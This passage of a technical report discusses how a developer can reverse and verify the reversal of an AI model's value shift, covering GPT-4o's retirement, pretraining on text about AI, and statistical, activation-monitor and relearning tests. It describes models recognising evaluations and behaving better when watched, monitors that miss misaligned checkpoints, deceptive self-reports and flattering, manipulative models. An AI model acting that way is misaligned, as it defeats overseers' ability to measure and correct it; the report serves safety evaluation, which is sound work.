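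On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it removed the model as planned. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that business customers could use it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The Chinese news site ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* reported in October 2026 that campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure, arguing that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o.

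*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes how some users wrote of grief and betrayal after the first withdrawal. Many treated the model as an individual. One had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". In the Japanese and English comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), some users mourn a friend, while others complain that GPT-5 reasoned poorly or performed unevenly. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman said attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

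In this case OpenAI replaced an older model with a newer one rather than rolling back a value shift, but a user attached to a shifted model would experience a rollback in much the same way. The flattering update of April 2025 was live for a few days, whereas GPT-4o had been available for over a year when OpenAI withdrew it. A slow shift that the developer discovers late would therefore be harder to reverse for social reasons, even if the developer still had the right checkpoint. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

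The protest also influenced later models. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This is the closest thing OpenAI has disclosed to the policy of matching current taste in the flattery example. Many of these users may have preferred a warm style before they used GPT-4o, so the feedback doesn't show that GPT-4o created the taste.

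A developer can soften the effect by giving notice and keeping both models available for a few months. It could also let users choose a style that resembles the old one, unless that style is the fault it wants to remove. None of these measures ends users' attachment quickly. Eight months after GPT-4o's retirement, ITHome counted 23,930 signatures on a petition to keep it, though the petition began before the model was first withdrawn.

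### Text that later models learn from

A value shift can enter later pretraining data through published text that the shifted model wrote and through text about the model, such as news reports and commentary.

Text that a deployed model wrote and that was posted online stays there after a rollback, and other developers may train on it too. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review, describes a proof that generative models repeatedly trained on their own output stabilize if the generated share of the data is small enough. With larger shares, the models can stop producing rarer kinds of text or degrade in other ways. This is known as model collapse, which *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also discusses. These results concern the stability of training and do not show that a particular value passes through the web to a later model.

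Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves either well or badly, and these made up about 1% of the training data for some models. They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

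| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI therefore affects how a model behaves when it answers as an AI assistant. But the harmful documents had a small effect, which did not extend to other scenarios. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model given these documents throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The increase in misalignment persisted after fine-tuning only when the researchers added such documents late in pretraining.

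The harmful documents in the main experiment came to about 5 billion tokens. Ten thousand articles about one misbehaving model, at 1,000 tokens each, would come to 10 million, or one five-hundredth as much. Publicity from a single incident therefore probably would not noticeably change a later model. The steady accumulation of reports and fiction about dangerous AI is more likely to, since removing most text about AI lowered misalignment considerably.

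Adding good text worked better than filtering out bad text, and much of its benefit lasted. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the fine-tuned models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time if their pretraining had included documents about well-behaved AI, and 34% if it had included only ordinary text. Adding these documents in the last 1% of pretraining was nearly as effective as including them throughout, so a developer can make this repair without repeating all of pretraining. Adding the documents lowered average scores across seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

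The study tested models on choosing between two written actions, which is much simpler than acting over a long task. The models were far behind the frontier, and the researchers had the budget for only one run of each. Their documents also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment, so a developer could not rely on them to prevent a new shift during fine-tuning.

Filtering also works less well on text that the shifted model wrote. Tice and colleagues used a word list to find text about AI, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. No such list identifies a cooking page or product review that a flattering model wrote. A developer can exclude web pages published after a certain date, but this also excludes everything people have written since.

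### Copies that other people hold

A developer can roll back only the copies it controls. If it has released the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running the shifted version. vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* presents this as an advantage, because people who host such models themselves do not lose them when a developer retires its own. It also means the developer cannot enforce a rollback. It can publish corrected weights and a warning within days, but each person with a copy decides whether to switch.

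A value shift may also spread beyond the developer's control through distilled models, for instance by subliminal learning. The claim that value shifts have spread this way between companies' models is an inference from experiments. The developer of the teacher model could warn customers who trained on its output, but only those customers can retrain their models.

Preserving a model by releasing its weights publicly makes any later withdrawal impossible. In July 2026, according to ITHome, a coalition asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that allows free reuse. The coalition argued that OpenAI's tests in 2024 had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings do not cover flattery or emotional dependence. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights, which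 would keep the model's retirement reversible. ITHome reported no response.

Keeping weights private doesn't ensure control either. In a July 2026 letter, which Willison describes in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

Even copies on the developer's own servers can take a long time to withdraw if customers have built software around them. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to programmers after removing it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for this access, and warns that website plugins may still depend on the smaller GPT-4o mini, which is due to shut down the same day. In an emergency, a developer could cut off a model whose values had shifted within hours, but doing so would break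 its customers' products.

### Actions in outside systems

When a model can send messages, move money or run commands, the effects of its actions remain after its weights are rolled back. People can remedy some of these effects. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a bank can refund a payment or cancel a loan that its model should not have recommended. Each remedy is a new action by whoever controls the outside system, and it may take minutes or months. Other actions, such as sending a confidential document to a stranger, have no remedy.

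The work of repair often falls to the people affected. After AI agents attacked a company's systems in July 2026, the company described its investigation in a statement that Willison quotes. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. They did not yet know which model had powered the agents. The account does not attribute the attack to a value shift, but a victim of a shifted model could face the same difficulties. The case also shows a benefit of open weights, since the company needed a model that no outside provider could restrict.

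People also act on a model's advice. ITHome reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. Courts may take years to decide these allegations, and if they prove correct, the most a court can usually order is compensation.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release, in which a new model first serves a small share of users, limits the damage done before the developer discovers a shift. If only a tenth of users had received the flattering model in the earlier example, average taste after five rounds would have been about 0.22 instead of 0.45. The other nine-tenths would also have supplied ratings unaffected by that model and a comparison group that would show whether tastes had changed.

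Staging protects less well against actions that the developer notices only after they have happened a set number of times. If an alarm sounds after 20 wrongful deletions, cutting traffic to a twentieth makes the alarm take 20 times as long to sound, but the same 20 deletions have happened by then. Staging helps more when a problem takes time to become visible, as changes in opinion and attachment do, or when a complaint takes a month to arrive, because fewer people are affected in the meantime.

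The developer still has to measure the right thing during the trial, which OpenAI did not do in its small trial of the April 2025 update. For actions that can't be remedied, a delay or human approval before each one protects better because it can stop even the first mistake.

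## How can one test whether a value change has been undone?

A developer needs evidence that a repair worked before returning the model to users or letting it write data for another round of self-training. Tests of the model can address two of the four senses of "undone", namely whether it behaves as it did before the change and whether it responds to training as it did before. Comparing the files confirms whether the third sense, matching weights, holds. No test of the model can show the fourth, that the outside world has recovered.

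A sensible order is to start with ordinary questions, then try unusual contexts, then examine the model's internal activity, and finally retrain it. The early tests take less work, so if the model fails one, the developer can go back to the repair without running the rest.

### Fixing the comparison before the repair

Testing whether a value change has been undone requires comparing the model with a control, an untouched copy of the checkpoint from before the change. Both models answer the same prompts under the same system prompt and sampling settings, and one judge scores the answers without being told which model wrote them. Old test scores are a poor substitute because the judge may have changed since.

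The control lacks any skills that the later training added, so some differences from it will be harmless. The developer can identify these by training a second copy of the old checkpoint for just as long on similar material that does not produce the shift. Such material may be hard to find after several rounds of self-training.

Before the repair, the developer also decides how large a difference it will accept. For example, the repaired model's rate of harmful answers might have to be within 1 percentage point of the control's. Anyone who sets the limit afterwards can choose one that the model happens to meet.

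Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a repair on 300 answers each, and every version has a true rate of 4%. By chance alone, the best version will score about 2%. The developer should therefore set some prompts aside and use them only once, on the version it has already chosen.

These prompts should also differ from the repair data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang et al.) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The more a test prompt's activity overlapped with the training prompts' activity before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to change both. A repair will therefore probably look most complete on prompts that resemble the repair examples, so the test is more reliable if its author has not seen those examples.

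### How many answers are enough

To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a developer needs roughly

answers per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With these values, telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 answers per model.

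A smaller test can easily miss such a difference, so failing to find one does not show that two models are equivalent. If the control gives two harmful answers out of 100 and the repaired model gives four, the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from the repaired model being 2.7 percentage points better to it being 6.7 points worse, so the repair could be complete or could have failed badly.

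Zhang and colleagues checked whether misaligned models scored worst on the same questions as the pretrained model. The average correlation was almost the same on a set of 24 questions (0.28) as on a set of 1,414 (0.30). The correlation for individual models was significant at the 1% level for none of the 16 models tested on the small set, but for three of the five tested on the large set.

To show equivalence, the developer calculates the 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts the repair only if the whole interval lies within the limit set in advance. If both models have the same true rate p and the limit is d, an 80% chance of passing requires about

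answers per model = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

| Aim of the test | True rates | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference | 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points | both 2% | 840 |
| Show equivalence within 1 point | both 2% | 3,360 |
| Show equivalence within 0.5 points | both 2% | 13,430 |

A repaired model that is slightly worse than the control, but still within the limit, needs more answers to pass.

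A test with no failures also leaves some doubt about the true failure rate, p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 answers, this chance is still about 5% when p is 1%, so a result with no failures is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. In general, the 95% upper confidence limit on p after such a result is approximately 3 ÷ n.

These calculations assume independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. With m answers to each question and a correlation of r between them,

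effective number of answers = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

*An Emergent Mirage* used a common design, with eight questions and 50 answers to each. If r, the correlation between answers to the same question, were 0.1, the 400 answers would give about as much information as 68 independent ones, and a test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Asking 400 different questions once each would be far more informative.

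### Errors by the judge

A judge model that makes mistakes also makes differences harder to see:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, true harmful-answer rates of 2% and 4% appear as about 3.6% and 5.1%. Telling the two rates apart then takes about 2,670 answers per model, instead of the 1,140 needed with a judge that makes no errors.

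The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often with both models. If the repair has made the model's answers longer or more polite, the judge may grade them more leniently, and a larger sample will not correct this bias. The developer can estimate the judge's error rates for each model by having people label a random sample of that model's answers.

Judges can also agree about a model as a whole but disagree about particular answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The two judges gave the same verdict, dangerous or safe, on all 36 training runs, but their kappa on individual answers was 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a repaired model is close to the threshold between safe and dangerous, a few disputed answers could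 change the verdict.

### Testing unusual contexts

Dubiński and colleagues wrote test questions in pairs to find misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the bad training data. In one pair, the first question asked how to make a quick buck and the second asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Their GPT-4o model trained partly on poisoned fish recipes never gave a misaligned answer to the first question, but did so 4.3% of the time on the second. The model was also as accurate as the original on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that benchmark would not have exposed the problem.

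The developer can take cues for the paired questions from the topics, formats and system prompts in the suspect data, if it has recorded where the data came from. It should also include variations of these cues, because in some experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment was still triggered by a system prompt that meant the opposite of the one used in training, and by harmless prompts of a similar form.

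Results for individual questions can also differ from the average. On some questions, misalignment was highest in models trained on a medium share of bad data and lower in models trained on more. A developer who looks only at the average could miss a question on which the repaired model still does badly.

Detecting rare failures requires large samples. The repaired insecure-code model still failed 0.41% of the time with the Python template. At that rate, a test of 300 independent answers has a 29% chance of finding no failures, and a developer needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

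Testing many contexts also makes it harder for a fully restored model to pass. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 contexts, and the results are independent, it will pass in all 20 only about 1% of the time. The developer therefore needs to collect more answers per context, or set wider limits in contexts where a failure would do little harm.

### When a model recognises the test

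A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Suppose a repaired model recognises 80% of test prompts and answers them all well, but gives harmful answers to 5% of the prompts it takes to be real. The measured rate of harmful answers will be 1%. If the model mistakes a tenth of real prompts for tests, the rate in use will be 4.5%.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions, and asked 12 models where each transcript came from, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A model that guesses scores 0.5.

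The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. Public transcripts may not match any one company's real traffic, so the scores are only a guide to performance in actual use.

These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when researchers ask them directly. They do not show how often a model considers the question unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. They also depend on the models having answered honestly. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity related to test recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour, so it would be unwise to ignore the problem.

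Comparing the repaired model with a control does not fully solve the problem of models recognising tests. If both models recognise the test and behave well, they will look equivalent even if they differ in real use. One may also recognise tests more often than the other. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning rose from 20% to 80% over training. A repair that uses many test-like prompts could plausibly have a similar effect and make the repaired model look better than the control.

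The developer can measure how well both models recognise its test by giving them transcripts from the test mixed with real ones. It can also have a judge check the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a graded scale for this check that separates hedged suspicion from confident recognition and also counts remarks about being in a simulation. A low count is weak evidence that a model didn't recognise the test, because it can do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

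Test prompts taken from real conversations, with permission, should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. One method is to remove the last answer from a real conversation and have the tested model write a new one. But the earlier answers still come from another model, and Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after they replaced up to nine messages. The best material for testing a repaired model is therefore real conversations with its earlier versions.

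### Inspecting internal activity

The next stage compares the two models' internal activity. Nghiem and colleagues developed a way to detect emergent misalignment from internal activity during fine-tuning. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five system prompts that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, and asked 30 questions under each prompt. The difference in average activity between the two sets of prompts gives a direction for that trait.

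During fine-tuning, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the checkpoint's average activity had moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs with known results used these seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using three datasets not used to fit it. It missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints (4 of 217) and raised false alarms for 2.0% of safe ones (5 of 251). A version using seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. In most of the dangerous runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the rise in misaligned answers, so it usually gave no early warning.

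The error rates were much worse in other conditions:

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Same models and fine-tuning method, new data | 1.8% |
| Training all the weights instead of LoRA adapters | about 22% |
| Qwen model with 14 billion weights, monitor not refitted | 100% |
| The same Qwen model, monitor refitted | 16.4% |

The monitor also failed when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, and refitting the monitor did not make it comparably reliable. Realignment always starts from such a model, so the 1.8% figure does not apply to it. The 6% threshold is also too coarse to show that a repaired model is within 1 point of its control.

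The seven measurements can still help a developer decide where to look. If the repaired model differs from the control along the sycophancy direction, for example, the developer can write more tests of flattery. A difference does not prove that anything is wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on safe advice about extreme sports, the Llama model's activity moved 72% as far as it did after training on dangerous advice, but misaligned answers stayed below 0.5%. The repair may also be incomplete even if the models match, because the shift may lie outside the seven directions.

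### Asking the model about itself

A developer can also ask a model whether it is harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They misaligned copies of each model with 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then realigned them with correct versions of the same material.

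To measure harmfulness, they drew ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept only the most harmful. They also had the models rate themselves in four ways, such as choosing between "good" and "evil" or giving a number. All scores run from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful).

| Training material | Harmful behaviour: misaligned → realigned | Self-rating: misaligned → realigned |
|---|---|---|
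| Trivia | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.23 |

Across 15 models, behaviour and self-rating correlated at 0.79. But after realignment on trivia, the self-ratings improved much more than the behaviour. The full GPT-4.1 model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, so the averages imply that mini and nano were still at about 0.56. A developer relying on their self-ratings would have overestimated the repair.

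The correlation also does not show that the models examined themselves. A model trained to answer trivia questions wrongly might call itself harmful because it gives wrong answers to questions about itself, and training on correct answers would reverse that. This explanation fits the code models less well. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have shaped the self-ratings directly, and that a deceptive model could misreport its values. The ratings also depended on how they asked. Self-reports can therefore give a developer a reason to investigate, but a reassuring self-report is weak evidence that a repair has worked.

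### The relearning-speed test

The last test checks for remaining traces of the value change by training the repaired model and the control on the same small amount of the unwanted data. The developer uses copies of both models on isolated machines, gives them no access to outside tools, and deletes them afterwards. The developer also keeps the copies' answers out of future training data.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example trains both copies on up to 200 sales transcripts, with the same learning rate and a fresh optimiser. Every few steps, it measures how often each copy recommends the bank's own loans, and it records the number of steps each takes to reach a fixed threshold. Then

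relearning savings = 1 − (repaired model's steps ÷ control's steps)

If the control takes 40 steps and the repaired model takes 16, the savings are 60%.

The two models being compared have to start with the same rate of unwanted answers. In the formula from Huang and colleagues, the speed of change is proportional to S × (1 − S), where S is the share of good answers. This product is 0.038 for a model with 4% unwanted answers and 0.020 for one with 2%, so the first model changes almost twice as fast at the start, even if no residue of the earlier change remains. If everything else in the formula stayed constant, the first model would reach 20% unwanted answers in about 28% fewer steps.

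To avoid these false savings, the developer can use the repair-run checkpoint whose rate of unwanted answers is closest to the control's. Alternatively, it can start counting for each model when that model reaches a common rate, such as 5%. The mix of unwanted answers should also match, since models with the same overall rate can favour different ones.

The developer also needs to check whether the repaired model learns everything faster. It can train fresh copies of both models on an unrelated habit, such as ending each answer with a proverb, and again compare how many training steps they need. The answers in the two datasets should have similar lengths, because length differences distorted the apparent speed of realignment in *An Emergent Mirage*. The developer can, for example, rewrite each answer until its token count is within 10% of its counterpart's. The table shows how to interpret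 some possible results.

| Unwanted data: control, repaired | Unrelated habit: control, repaired | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, 16 steps | 40 steps, 40 steps | Residue that favours the old behaviour |
| 40 steps, 16 steps | 40 steps, 16 steps | Faster learning in general |
| 40 steps, 40 steps | 40 steps, 40 steps | No residue found with this dose |

To allow for the effect of data order, the developer can train both models on the same six random orders. If there were no real difference between the models, the same one would be faster in all six only about 3% of the time. Measurements during training are also noisy. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 200 answers has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so it is safer to require two measurements in a row above the threshold.

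A clear difference would show that the model's training history makes it easier to shift again. It would not prove that the repaired model behaves badly now, or that it contains a complete set of old values that could reappear. The cause could be the original value change, the repair, or other training on the same subject. The second control helps to separate these explanations.

Equal speeds are also limited evidence that the change was undone. The dose may have been so strong that both models learned immediately, or the developer may have hidden the difference by training too many weights, as happened in the experiments by Kane and colleagues. Other data might expose a residue that the sales transcripts do not, and the model might respond differently to reinforcement learning than to supervised fine-tuning. If the developer plans more self-training, the most relevant dose is therefore one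 round of that procedure, applied to copies of both models.
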